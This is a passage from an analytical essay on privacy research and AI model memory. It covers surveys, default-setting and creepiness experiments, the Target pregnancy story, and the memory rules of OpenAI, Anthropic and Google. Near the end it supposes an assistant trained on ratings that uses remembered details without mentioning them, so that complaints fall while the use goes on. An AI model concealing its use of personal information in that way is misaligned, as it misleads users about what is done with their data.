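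Dienlin and colleagues also surveyed 1,403 Germans three times, six months apart, in 2014 and 2015. People who were more concerned about privacy than others reported sharing slightly less (−0.09). People also reported sharing slightly less at times when they were more concerned than usual (−0.10). Changes in concern didn't predict changes in sharing six months later.

A more specific question worked much better. The researchers listed ten pieces of information, including health, finances and home address, and asked how sensible it was to disclose each one online. The answers correlated at 0.66 with how often people said they shared those things. Part of this may be self-justification, because people who already share something have a reason to call it sensible, and the study relied on self-reported sharing. Even so, it suggests that a survey asking "Are you concerned about privacy?" would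 be a poor guide to who wants memory. Asking users separately whether ChatGPT should remember their diet and their illnesses would probably reveal more.

### What people tell chatbots

Tran, Lu and colleagues found the same apparent conflict when they surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for their recent paper, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Eighty-two percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for email or social media posts. But 47 percent said they discussed health with ChatGPT, 35 percent discussed their finances and 13 percent asked for legal guidance.

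These figures, which Tran and colleagues describe as a stark disconnect, would conflict only if users thought that sensitive information should never be shared with anyone. People also consider what they tell a doctor highly sensitive, and they tell the doctor because they need help. Similarly, someone can discuss a rash with ChatGPT and still not want the conversation shared further.

The same people were, on average, unwilling to also let a chatbot see their search history, emails or device data in return for more personalized answers. They rated their willingness on a scale from 0 to 100, and the offer of a premium subscription worth $200 a month didn't change that result. Some individuals may have been willing, and people lose nothing by turning down an imaginary subscription. But Google's Personal Intelligence offers almost exactly this trade, so the result is more useful than a general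 measure of concern.

Each participant also judged 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the conversations and why. People found the sharing more acceptable if they had given consent, or if the conversations had been anonymized or stripped of identifying details. The researchers detected no difference between hospitals and technology companies as recipients, or between research and advertising as purposes.

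That fits badly with contextual integrity, which predicts that the recipient matters a great deal. People may have thought nobody outside the conversation should have it without permission, so who the outsider was hardly mattered. With seven details changing at once, they may also have looked mainly for the word "consent". The scenarios were about passing conversations to others, so they don't show how people feel when ChatGPT uses an old conversation to answer a new question.

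### Weighing costs against benefits

The simplest explanation for this is that people care about privacy and also about other things. Researchers use the term "privacy calculus" for the idea that people share information when they expect the benefits to outweigh the downsides. Dienlin and colleagues cite several studies in which expected benefits helped predict what people shared. On this account, there is no paradox in the worried shopper answering Luci's questions, because they want a good jacket more than they mind the questions.

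Personalization makes the tradeoff unusually direct, because a service can't be tailored to people without information about them. People want tailored service but object to the data collection, a finding called the personalization-privacy paradox. In 2006 Naveen Awad and M. S. Krishnan reported one form of it, in which the consumers who most wanted companies to be open about the data they held were also among the least willing to be profiled.

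A better memory page may not win over doubtful users, because the people who most want the page may read it and then turn memory off. Those users would have got what they wanted, but a company that judged the page by how many people kept memory on would count it as a failure.

People can want the benefits of memory and dislike the privacy risks without contradicting themselves. But they can only weigh risks that they know about. A user can see that ChatGPT remembered their camera, but it is much harder to estimate the chance that an entry about their health will someday influence an ad or turn up in an email. If people don't know the risks, accepting the trade doesn't show that they thought it was worth it.

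### Starting points and defaults

People also value the same privacy differently depending on whether they already have it. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) showed this with gift cards at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Women who completed a short survey could have a $10 card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their name. Some received one card and could swap it for the other. Others chose between the two, with one or the other listed first.

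In standard economic theory, a shopper should take the anonymous card if

*u*($10, anonymous) > *u*($12, named)

where *u* is how much she values each combination of money and privacy. The card she happens to be holding isn't part of the formula, so about the same share should pick the anonymous card in every group.

| Starting point | Ended with the anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Given the anonymous $10 card | 52.1% |
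| Free choice, anonymous card listed first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, named card listed first | 26.7% |
| Given the named $12 card | 9.7% |

If the groups in the first and last rows were otherwise alike, about 10 percent of shoppers would have chosen anonymity and about 48 percent the extra money, whichever card they got. The remaining 42 percent would have kept the card they were given. A store could therefore report that nine in ten customers were happy to be tracked or that half refused to sell their privacy for $2, depending on whether it handed out only named cards or only anonymous ones.

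People often want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the gap seems especially large for privacy. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) puts the ratio between the two amounts at 5.47 in the gift card study, compared with an average of 2.92 for other goods. Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein found a wider gap in a 2019 survey of Americans. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would want $80 a month to give companies access to it.

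The low figures come from asking people to buy privacy. Solove describes a survey in which Gmail users rated the automatic scanning of their emails 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness. Only about 35 percent would pay for a service without it, and the median they would pay was $15 a year. The rest may not have minded the scanning much, or they may have thought they shouldn't have to pay to stop a company reading their mail. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

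The students in the pizza study chose among four bitcoin wallets with different privacy features. According to Stanford News, many of their choices depended on the order in which the wallets were listed, and students who had said they cared more about privacy chose much like the rest. Describing the features in more detail made little difference. An assistant's default memory setting has a stronger advantage than first place on a list, because users who do nothing keep it.

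Opt-out rates can therefore be very low. Solove cites a survey finding that only 0.5 percent of American bank customers had used their right to stop banks sharing their data. Refusal rates can be much higher when companies have to ask. Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to get permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Published estimates of how many people agree vary with who is counted, but in most of them the majority refuse.

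The two cases involve different data and are about twenty years apart, so the default can't explain the whole difference. Apple's prompt also offers people little in return for accepting tracking. More people would presumably agree to a prompt about memory, because memory can save them from repeating themselves. But the difference is large enough that leaving a default unchanged is poor evidence of what someone would choose if asked.

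### Choosing without knowing the risk

Some researchers attribute the paradox to temptation, arguing that people can't resist an immediate reward even though they know they will regret giving up their privacy. Cofone thinks uncertainty is a better explanation, because people who don't know what a company will do with their data, or how likely they are to be harmed, may sensibly take the immediate benefit.

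The two accounts imply different choices. Someone who fears temptation should want to commit to privacy early, like a dieter who keeps no cake in the house, while someone who is unsure should want to wait for more information.

Cofone tested this with 357 Americans, who could have a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let a website publish their name and favourite Starbucks drink. They could decide at once or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. The vouchers arrived at the same time whenever they decided. In one group, waiting reduced the value of either voucher by a dollar, and in another, deciding at once reduced it by a dollar.

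| | Private voucher now | Public voucher now | Decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding now costs $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment. Many switched to waiting when deciding early cost a dollar. Charging for waiting had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The 61 percent who waited in the last group got an extra dollar for doing so, and may have just wanted the money. The charge for waiting could also change fewer people's choices than the bonus could, because only 22 percent waited when it was free. People who gave up money show their preferences more clearly, but only 17 paid to wait and 12 paid to commit to privacy early, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people badly wanted more information,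 it is also odd that 78 percent decided at once when waiting was free, though some may have just wanted to finish.

Svirsky (2025) also found evidence that people avoid information about privacy even when it is free. Participants chose between a 50-cent bonus and no bonus, knowing that one option would mean giving out their Facebook profile. They could click a button to find out which. Fifty-six percent didn't click, and only 40 percent kept their profile private. Yet when people were shown the tradeoff directly, many would give up nearly an hour's wages to keep it private.

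Some participants seem to have avoided clicking because they preferred not to know, so that they could take the money without feeling that they had sold anything. Indifference doesn't explain it, because indifferent people wouldn't give up an hour's wages. Users may leave a memory page unopened for a similar reason. This limits what transparency can achieve, since some users will not open the page however good it is.

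### Giving up on privacy

Users may also leave a setting alone because they think changing it would be pointless. In 2015 Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper called this resignation. In their survey of American adults, 58 percent agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little of it. Resigned people may hand over their data as readily as people who don't mind sharing it.

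Solove argues that resignation is a rational response. Nobody can read the privacy policies of every company that holds their data or work out how those companies will combine it over the years. Someone who spent a weekend changing settings would fix only a small part of the problem. Companies can also make protecting privacy more tiresome than giving it up, and then point to how few people protect it.

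The ChatGPT users in Tran and colleagues' survey mostly doubted that their conversations would stay private, but kept having them. They may have been resigned to a lack of privacy. Jarin and colleagues found failed deletions, which give users some reason to feel that way.

People who are resigned to tracking and people who are indifferent to it both leave their settings untouched, so it is hard to tell them apart by their behavior. Asking them helps, although agreeing with two gloomy survey statements takes little effort. A better test is to give people an easy control and see what they do with it. So many people refused tracking when Apple's prompt appeared that most were unlikely to have been indifferent. But refusing took only one tap, so the refusals don't show how strongly people objected.

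### Solove's objection to the paradox

Solove thinks there is no paradox to explain. People who say they value privacy are making a general statement, while people who give a shop their address for a small discount are judging one particular risk. A customer might sell an address to a retailer for a dollar, expecting some catalogues, but refuse to sell it to a stalker at any price. The sale therefore doesn't show how much the customer values the address, let alone privacy.

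Solove reads several of the standard experiments in this way. The customers of the cheap DVD shop gave their income to a business covered by strict European privacy law, so they may have expected no harm. In a study of social media profiles, people freely listed their religion, politics and sexual orientation, but the odds that a man would list his phone number were three times those for a woman. This pattern makes sense if women were thinking about who might call, rather than protecting whatever information was most sensitive.

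People can also value privacy without wanting much of it themselves. Someone who happily leaves ChatGPT's memory on may still think it important that a person hiding from a violent partner can turn it off. Counting users' settings doesn't measure that opinion, because it shows only what each person did with their own account.

Solove's argument is persuasive against anyone who infers from loyalty card use that people don't care about privacy. It works less well against Norberg and colleagues, who compared what people said they would disclose with what they did disclose, for the same kinds of information. Solove could answer, correctly, that predicting on a questionnaire what one would disclose is a different situation from being asked for it. But if any change of situation is enough to explain a mismatch, almost no behaviour could conflict with what people say.

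The objection also applies to surveys. If researchers can't infer how much people value privacy in general from one purchase, they also can't conclude that people who worry about privacy in general object to an assistant remembering their diet. Solove doesn't treat stated attitudes as people's true preferences either, since they are also easy to influence. To learn whether people want assistants to remember them, researchers would have to study the decisions people make about assistants' memory.

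### What an on-by-default memory setting can reveal

Suppose a company turns memory on by default and reports that 90 percent of its users have it on. Some of those users want memory, but others have never heard of it, have given up on privacy settings, or meant to turn it off and forgot. Those who have never heard of it aren't expressing a preference by leaving it on, and they may be a large group, as they were among the ChatGPT users in Wang and colleagues' study.

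The other 10 percent are more informative. They had to learn about the setting, find it and change it, so most of them probably objected to something. Their number is better read as a minimum, since it leaves out people who object but never changed the setting. Some may have had a narrower complaint, such as one embarrassing entry, and used the main switch because they found it first.

A company could learn much more by varying the default. It could start half of its new users, chosen at random, with memory on and the other half with it off, and tell both groups about the setting. Suppose 90 percent of the first group kept it on and 30 percent of the second group turned it on. As with the gift cards, about 30 percent of users would want memory enough to switch it on and 10 percent would object enough to switch it off. The other 60 percent would keep whichever setting the company chose, so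 they would account for two thirds of the 90 percent who kept memory on.

Requiring every new user to choose would remove the default, but people would be choosing before they had seen what memory does. Asking them again after a month would help, if the question was the same both times. The fall from 91 to 26 percent in Wang and colleagues' study compares answers to two different questions.

Users' actions within the product can also provide evidence of what they want. A user who tells ChatGPT to remember something clearly wants it to keep that fact. Users who don't ask may want the same, since ChatGPT already saves most things without being asked. Similarly, someone who opens a temporary chat to discuss a medical test wants that conversation kept out of memory, but someone who discusses the same test in an ordinary chat may want that too and not know that temporary chats exist.

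The setting also stays the same while the feature it controls changes. A user who left memory on in 2024 accepted a list of short notes. By 2026, the same decision could also cover past chats, connected email and the use of memory to choose ads. Leaving memory on doesn't show that the user would have agreed to each addition.

Even a carefully designed choice would be hard to interpret if one switch covered everything. Someone who wants ChatGPT to remember a nut allergy but nothing about a possible pregnancy would count simply as a user who wants memory.

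## What the feeling of creepiness responds to

Someone can leave an assistant's memory on and still find it creepy. A company that only counts how many users turn memory off would miss this discomfort, which might be a sign that the assistant has done something the user objects to. But people also call dolls and empty car parks creepy, so the feeling is useful evidence only if researchers can work out what causes it.

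### How researchers measure creepiness

*Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)* (Langer and König, 2018) defines creepiness as an uncomfortable emotional response combined with a sense of ambiguity. Its questionnaire has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Half are about the emotion, such as having had "a queasy feeling", and half are about ambiguity, such as not knowing how to judge the situation or behave in it.

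The researchers developed the scale using a video in which someone's computer freezes and won't restart. Before they can send a text asking a friend for help, a stranger phones, says he is Chris from Computer Solutions, describes the problem correctly and offers to fix it. Among 300 Americans and 302 Germans, average ratings for both halves of the scale fell between 4.4 and 4.7. Some viewers thought a hacker had caused the problem, some suspected surveillance, and others described a call from customer support.

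The call could be creepy because viewers don't know whether Chris wants to help or to rob them (ambiguity about intent). They may also be surprised that he knows about a message nobody has sent, or think he has broken a norm by reading someone else's screen. The video contains all three possible causes, so the ratings don't show which of them made the call creepy.

The scale also gives a lot of weight to ambiguity, so someone who knows exactly what a company did and is appalled by it might score only in the middle. Langer and König dropped a statement about not knowing whether one's treatment was OK, because answers to it were linked to both halves of the scale.

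Ambiguity about intent may be enough to make a situation creepy, though. In the last of their four studies, experimenters approached people and asked them to fill in a questionnaire. People found this creepier at night than during the day. The experimenters knew nothing about the people they approached, so surprise at what someone knew can't explain the difference, although darkness may have made people feel less safe in general.

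Woźniak, Karolus and colleagues (2021), in *Creepy Technology*, measure first impressions of a device instead of a situation. Their scale has eight questions, again answered from 1 to 7, and the score is

*C* = 1.5(*q*₁ + *q*₂) + (*q*₃ + *q*₄ + *q*₅) + (*q*₆ + *q*₇ + *q*₈)

The first group of questions covers implied malice, such as the belief that the designer had immoral intentions. The second covers undesirability, such as looking bizarre or making the wearer uneasy in public. The last covers unpredictability, such as having no clear purpose. Two of its answers are scored in reverse because the questions are worded positively. A multiplier of 1.5 gives the groups equal weight, and total scores range from 9 to 63.

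To test the scale, the researchers showed 100 people a video of someone logging in to a computer, either by typing a password or with a device that reads brain waves. The password scored 22 and the brain-wave device 35. More than half of that gap came from undesirability and only about 2 points from implied malice, so in this test "creepy" largely meant odd-looking. An assistant's memory has no appearance and an obvious purpose, so it might score low even if it kept notes that users would hate. *Creepy Assistant* (Phinnemore, Reza and colleagues, 2023) presents a separate scale for new voice assistants.

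### Experiments on what puts people off

Advertising researchers have come closer to isolating the causes of creepiness, because they can show everyone the same ad and change only the explanation beside it. Most of them measured interest in the ad, so their results show what puts people off, but creepiness may not always be the reason.

Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, asked 149 people how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that Facebook should use each of 30 methods to choose ads. People agreed more with the use of information they had stated (4.08) than information Facebook had inferred (3.11). They also agreed more with the use of their activity on Facebook (4.58) than their activity elsewhere (3.05). The researchers compare this with norms between friends. Someone may tell a friend that they are trying to lose weight, but would probably mind if the friend guessed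 it aloud, even correctly, or told another friend.

Kim and colleagues then ran two experiments in which they told people that an ad was targeted at them. In the first, 449 people browsed a list of films and saw an ad for a bookstore. In the second, 348 people filled in a short profile and saw an ad for an art gallery. The table shows how interested people were in visiting the shop and buying from it.

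| Ad | Explanation beside it | Interest (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Bookstore | None | 3.87 |
| Bookstore | Based on clicks on this site | 3.56 |
| Bookstore | Based on clicks on another site | 2.83 |
| Art gallery | None | 2.96 |
| Art gallery | Based on information you stated | 3.10 |
| Art gallery | Based on information we inferred | 2.52 |

Telling people that an ad was based on inferred information or on clicks from another site lowered their interest compared with giving no explanation. The other explanations made no reliable difference. Other groups rated how well such ads would suit them, and their ratings were similar whichever source they read about. The drop in interest therefore wasn't simply due to people expecting ads based on inferences to be worse.

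However, the gallery experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of inference. People who read that the ad used information they had stated knew what that information was, because they had just filled in a profile. The explanation that mentioned inference didn't include what the company had inferred, so people had to imagine it. If it had included a harmless guess, such as "you like art", the experiment could have shown whether people object to inference itself or to not knowing what a company has inferred about them.

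*Unraveling the personalization paradox* (Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues, 2015) compared open with hidden data collection. Half of the 120 participants read an article saying that Facebook's users know it uses their data to choose ads, while the other half read that users don't know. Participants then imagined messaging a friend on Facebook about a car loan and saw an ad that was either loosely or closely related to the message. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to click the ad and how vulnerable it made them feel, with items such as "exposed" and "unsafe".

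| What the article said | Match between ad and message | Wish to click | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users know | Loose | 2.67 | 4.25 |
| Users know | Close | 4.38 | 3.99 |
| Users don't know | Loose | 2.94 | 3.66 |
| Users don't know | Close | 3.16 | 4.62 |

A closely matched ad made people much keener to click when they believed that Facebook's users knew about the data collection. If they believed that users didn't know, the match hardly changed their wish to click and made them feel more vulnerable. Surprise can't easily explain this, because all participants had read an article about the practice before they saw the ad. The two articles differed over whether Facebook's users in general knew, so a broken norm would explain the result at least as well.

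Aguirre and colleagues also ran real ads on Facebook for a financial company. Showing the ad to people who had said they liked financial services raised the share who clicked from 0.017 to 0.077 percent. When the ad's content also reflected their age, gender and location, the share fell to 0.032 percent. An ad for dog food showed a similar drop.

People can also object when nobody has hidden anything. *Getting too personal* (2008), by Tiffany Barnett White and three colleagues, tested marketing emails on undergraduates. Some emails used little more than a name and home town, while others used details such as what the student liked to read or cook. Very personal emails made students less willing to respond if the company didn't explain how the details related to the offer, though mainly among students who saw little use in the service. The researchers call this reactance, the urge to push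 back against pressure. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Personal information in e-mail marketing can backfire, study indicates*, the students had volunteered the information, so they were objecting to how the company used it. An unexplained detail probably makes people wonder why the company included it, so the intent is again ambiguous.

### Target and the pregnant teenager

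The most famous story about creepy personalization comes from Charles Duhigg, who reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in February 2012 that the American retailer Target had found a way to predict which customers were pregnant. Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, had identified about 25 products, such as unscented lotion and certain supplements, that he could use together to give each shopper a pregnancy score. Target used the scores to decide who should get coupons for baby products.

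According to the article, a man came into a Target store near Minneapolis, angry that the company had sent such coupons to his daughter, who was still at school. The manager apologized, then phoned a few days later to apologize again. On that call the father apologized, because he had since learned his daughter was pregnant.

Kim and colleagues, like many other writers, retell the episode as fact and call the inference accurate. Target almost certainly did try to predict pregnancy, since Pole described the model on the record. But the account of the scene in the store came from an employee, and Duhigg's article doesn't name the employee, the father or the daughter. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate, without saying which.

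Even if the conversation took place, it doesn't show that the model identified the daughter as pregnant. She might have bought something obvious, or Target might have sent the same coupons to many young women. One correct prediction also doesn't show how often the model was wrong, since a woman who isn't pregnant can throw away a diaper coupon.

In the Target story, the father first complained that the company was encouraging a schoolgirl to get pregnant, not that it was surveilling her. The people who found the story creepy were mostly its readers. In the version they heard, Target inferred the daughter's pregnancy from harmless purchases and revealed it to her father, whom she hadn't told. The story illustrates well why people fear such inferences, but it is weak evidence of what companies could infer in 2012.

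### Intuitive and considered concern

People who call something creepy often go on using it. To find out why, Chanda Phelan, Cliff Lampe and Paul Resnick of the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI) interviewed 37 undergraduates. The students came from a course that offered credit for installing a browser extension that recorded their visits to social media and other websites. According to UMSI's *Users feel both creeped out, unworried over online privacy* (2016), the researchers concluded that people have two kinds of privacy concern. Intuitive concern is a gut feeling about an intrusion, while considered concern comes from weighing its risks and benefits.

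This suggests two ways people's words and actions can differ. Some people act on their gut feeling and never weigh the risks, although they might express serious worries if an interviewer asked them to consider them. Others have a strong gut feeling of unease that remains even after they weigh the risks and decide to accept them. *It's Creepy, But It Doesn't Bother Me*, the study's title, quotes an example of the second attitude.

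The distinction may also help explain two seemingly conflicting findings about usefulness. In Woźniak and colleagues' test, how creepy people found a login method was almost uncorrelated with how useful they found it (0.03). Yet in *Getting too personal*, students who saw a use for the service minded personal details less. Usefulness may help people decide to accept something without making it feel less creepy.

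The researchers inferred the two kinds of concern from what students said and didn't measure them separately. The students had also accepted course credit for being tracked, which gave them a reason to say the tracking didn't bother them. But if the distinction is right, a user who calls ChatGPT's memory creepy and leaves it on may have decided that the feature is worth the discomfort, rather than being confused.

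### Surprise at what ChatGPT remembers

People can be unpleasantly surprised by what an assistant remembers, even when they provided the information themselves. For *AI Never Forgets* (2026), Chen, Molina and colleagues interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from diverse backgrounds about its memory. Most had what the researchers call a negative expectancy violation, meaning that what they learned about ChatGPT's memory of them was worse than they had expected. They wanted to see more of what ChatGPT stored and to have more control over it.

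ChatGPT's notes come mainly from users' own messages, so taking them doesn't require spying. Many users in Wang and colleagues' study didn't know that it kept notes at all, which may explain some of the surprise. People also expect listeners to forget, whereas the interviewees thought ChatGPT never forgot anything. They thought its memory was detailed, accurate and unemotional, unlike a person's. They were partly mistaken about its accuracy, since Dash and colleagues' audit found little or no support for about one entry in eleven.

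The interviewees also thought that being remembered, whether by ChatGPT or by a person, helped build a relationship. Twenty interviews can't show how common these reactions are, and people who never look at what ChatGPT has stored may never have them.

In April 2025 some users complained about the use of an even less secret piece of information, their names. TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT had started using them unprompted, sometimes in the text it showed while working through a problem. Willison called this "creepy and unnecessary". Some users said they had never told ChatGPT their name or had turned memory off. The change came soon after the memory upgrade of April 10, but it wasn't clear whether the two were connected.

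A name is one of the least revealing facts an assistant can use. Many users give one when they open an account, and ChatGPT didn't need to infer it. The complaints make more sense as a reaction to a personal detail that served no purpose, as in the marketing emails, and that came from a source users didn't know. People who had turned memory off also had reason to wonder whether the setting worked. But the complaints were posts on social media, and nobody counted the users who liked being called by name or didn't notice.

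Research on using customers' names in marketing has had mixed results. *What's in a “Name”?* analysed more than 10 million emails from one website and found that customers responded badly to greetings that used their name. In other large experiments, adding the recipient's name to the subject line made people more likely to open the email. People are probably put off by seeing their name where they don't expect it, such as on a calculator, but not where they are used to it, such as at the top of a letter.

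Expectations also help explain why some remembered details can be welcome and others unsettling. Axios' reporter once asked ChatGPT for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT remembered the dislike of lentils from then on. The reporter's article presents this as ordinary personalization, but it treats the "Half Moon Bay" sign in Willison's dog picture as context collapse, in which information from one part of someone's life spills into another. Both details came from earlier chats, but a home town, unlike a food preference in a meal plan, has no obvious place in a picture of a dog dressed as a pelican.

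### Whether the feeling fades

If the discomfort comes from unfamiliarity, companies could reasonably wait for it to pass. When phone companies introduced caller ID, critics attacked it as an invasion of the caller's privacy. Now many people won't answer a call from a hidden number. Assistants have had memory for only a few years, and people may get used to it too.

Aguirre and colleagues found some evidence that discomfort can fade. In January 2013 the Dutch government began enforcing a rule that websites must ask permission before using cookies, small files that let a site recognize its visitors. Clicks on a Dutch financial company's personalized ads immediately fell by 11 percent. After nine weeks they were above their earlier level and still rising. The researchers think people became used to the data collection and came to appreciate the openness.

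They may be right, but people could also have learned to dismiss the notices without reading them. People who refused cookies may have stopped getting personalized ads, which would leave a more willing audience. The data came from one company, with no comparison from a country without the rule. It recorded clicks, not feelings, so it can't show whether users who stopped objecting felt comfortable or had given up.

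People may instead be noticing a real breach. Kim and colleagues' results support this, because the ad stayed the same and interest fell only when people learned that the company had inferred something about them or followed them from another site. If people were just nervous about targeted ads in general, any reminder of the targeting should have put them off. Under contextual integrity, inference and cross-site tracking would also be changes worth examining.

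The two accounts predict different effects from explaining a practice. An explanation should help someone who is uneasy because the practice is new or unclear. If the practice breaks a norm they care about, an accurate explanation should make the unease worse, as it did with the ads based on inferences. Nobody in those experiments saw the same explanation every day for months, so the experiments can't show whether the objection would last.

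Discomfort is an unreliable guide to whether an assistant has done something wrong. A broken norm isn't enough to cause it, since few people would call a shop creepy for overcharging them. Discomfort also depends on trust. Aguirre and colleagues found that showing an ad on a more trusted website could offset the harm done by hidden data collection, even though the collection was the same. A trusted company could therefore do something people would object to without making them uneasy, while a distrusted one could alarm them just by using their name. Still, if a user finds an assistant creepy, that is a good reason to check what it did.

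### Using information without showing it

People can feel uneasy about a use of their information only if they notice or suspect it. Suppose that *n* is the share of users who notice, and *r* is the share of those users who object. Then the share who feel uncomfortable is

*D* = *n* × *r*

If half of all users notice that an assistant has used a health detail, and 40 percent of those who notice object, then 20 percent of all users feel uncomfortable. If the company makes the use harder to spot, so that only 5 percent notice, the share who feel uncomfortable falls to 2 percent. But the assistant is still using the same detail, and as many people as before would object if they knew.

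In Aguirre and colleagues' experiment, the people who felt least vulnerable were those who believed the collection was hidden but saw the loosely related ad. Their vulnerability score was 3.66, and the closely related ad raised it to 4.62. A company that collected data in secret could therefore make people feel safer by making its ads vaguer, without collecting any less. In the email data behind *What's in a “Name”?*, customers responded well when the website used their preferences to choose products without saying so.

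Duhigg's article describes Target deliberately hiding its pregnancy predictions from customers. An unnamed Target executive said that some women had reacted badly to the pregnancy coupons, so Target began placing ads for diapers beside ads for things like lawn mowers to make the baby products seem to be there by chance. The executive said that women used the coupons as long as they didn't think anyone had spied on them. Like the story about the father, this account rests on one anonymous source. If it is true, Target kept predicting pregnancies and only made women less likely to find out.

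An AI company could end up in the same position without intending to deceive anyone. In the 87-person comparison of answers with and without memory, people liked answers less when the model had instructions to mention what it remembered. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings might teach it to use memories without mentioning them. Complaints would fall, and the company could easily conclude that users had become comfortable with memory.

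An assistant that uses remembered information without mentioning it isn't always hiding something. Someone who has told an assistant about a nut allergy doesn't need a reminder with every recipe, and wouldn't be upset to learn why the recipes have no nuts. Hiding the use is a problem when the user would object on finding out. It can also make the discovery worse, because the user learns about the use and the secrecy together.

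Companies have less reason to hide practices that people accept. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure on a loyalty scheme's website with 1,862 users. Half saw suggested products under the heading "Recommended", and half saw "Recommended based on what you've shared with us". The longer heading raised the average click rate from 0.08 to 0.12 but didn't increase spending. Target would probably have lost some customers if it had been equally open.

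## How an assistant can decide what to infer, keep, use and mention

Complaints can fall just because users notice less of what an assistant infers or remembers, so a company needs rules for its assistant that apply whether or not anyone notices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published some, and researchers have tested several others.

### What the companies' rules cover

The three companies apply their main rule about sensitive facts at different stages. Anthropic limits what Claude keeps. By default, Claude saves nothing about subjects such as health or religion. Anthropic says that if a user turns these topics on, Claude starts saving them but doesn't go back through older chats. Claude also tells users when it won't store something, such as a government ID number.

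Google says Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, but will discuss that data if the user asks. Google also says Gemini will try to explain which information from connected apps it used in an answer, and that users can ask if it doesn't.

OpenAI lets ChatGPT remember sensitive information that users share and relies on users to make corrections afterwards, for instance by marking a source as not relevant. OpenAI says it may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even if the user has turned memory off or opened a temporary chat.

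These differences matter for the user who asked for dinners without alcohol or raw fish and later wants help with a work trip. Anthropic's default would keep "User is pregnant" out of Claude's memory, but Claude could still guess it from a saved diet. Google's rule applies to that guess, although the wording "aims to" commits Google only to trying. OpenAI's statement is about what users share, and this user shared only a diet. OpenAI's help article has no separate rule for sensitive conclusions that ChatGPT draws itself.

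Rules about sensitive topics also don't cover most of the mistakes Google reports from its own testing. Gemini might plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, or recommend heavy metal concerts to someone who once bought tickets for a brother. It might suggest a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. The most hurtful of Google's examples is an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. Gemini could suggest that dinner using only a date and a name, without drawing on a sensitive entry.

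OpenAI and Anthropic also publish general documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) said that personalization should never override any principle above the "guideline" level, the lowest in its hierarchy. A remembered preference could therefore change an answer's style but not cancel a firmer rule. OpenAI said on the OpenAI Podcast that the Model Spec doesn't fully cover some product features, including memory. It later announced new guidance on memory and personalization in a note of October 29, 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which names the topics but doesn't include the rules. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and mostly explain the reasons for them. Documents like these can tell a model to care about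 honesty and the user's independence, but the model still has to work out how those values apply to using a food preference in a travel plan.

### How much evidence a guess needs

A company could also set a standard of evidence for guesses on any topic. The system that Jiang and colleagues built for PersonaMem-v3 drops anything the user supposedly likes if a language model's confidence in it is below 0.75. The remaining items must also reach a required score, which for a passing interest means three explicit actions.

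If the system treated the dinner request as one explicit action, the guess about pregnancy would fail. Three such requests would give it enough support, but they might not make pregnancy any more likely than some other explanation. Let *E* be the requests, *A* the possibility that the user is pregnant, and *B* the possibility that the user follows a religious rule against alcohol and dislikes sushi. By Bayes' rule,

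P(*A* | *E*) / P(*B* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)]

The first ratio on the right compares how well the two possibilities explain the requests. If both explain the requests equally well, the ratio is 1, and repeated requests don't make either possibility more likely. Requests that continued for two years would be evidence against pregnancy, but the system's score would keep rising. Counting supporting actions works for inferring a taste in films, where more of the same behaviour is better evidence. To infer the reason for a behaviour, the assistant needs evidence that would be surprising if its guess were wrong, such as a question about maternity leave.

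### What to leave out of memory

The survey by Xu and colleagues produced a list of 15 kinds of information that people wanted an assistant to forget:

- identifying details, health, finances, and legal or official proceedings;
- career-sensitive information, sex and the body, romantic relationships, and family;
- tense relationships with other people, emotional vulnerability, negative views of oneself, and traumatic events;
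- stigmatized activities, ethnic and cultural background, and beliefs.

Some items on this list are narrower than they look. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology but not that they are job hunting while still employed. Everyone surveyed had at some point wanted an assistant to forget something, so the list is better evidence of what people may want left out than of how many want it left out.

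A rule based on the list works only if software can recognize the categories. Xu and colleagues had three people label 1,300 messages for all 15 categories, then compared language models' labels with the majority's. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94 percent of the labels the majority had applied, but the majority had not applied about a third of the labels it gave. Their system, FENCE, uses a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which runs on the user's side and found 82 percent. In FENCE, a missed label can let a private conversation into memory, while a mistaken one keeps out a conversation that might have been useful later.

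Even a correct label can lead to the wrong decision. One participant said a novelist would want an assistant to remember a character's traumatic past. Another might have preferred FENCE to remove only the identifying details and keep the rest of the conversation. People also found it hard to fix problems afterwards. When Xu and colleagues gave the 15 participants an ordinary memory page without FENCE's rules, only three found it without help, and seven asked the assistant to forget.

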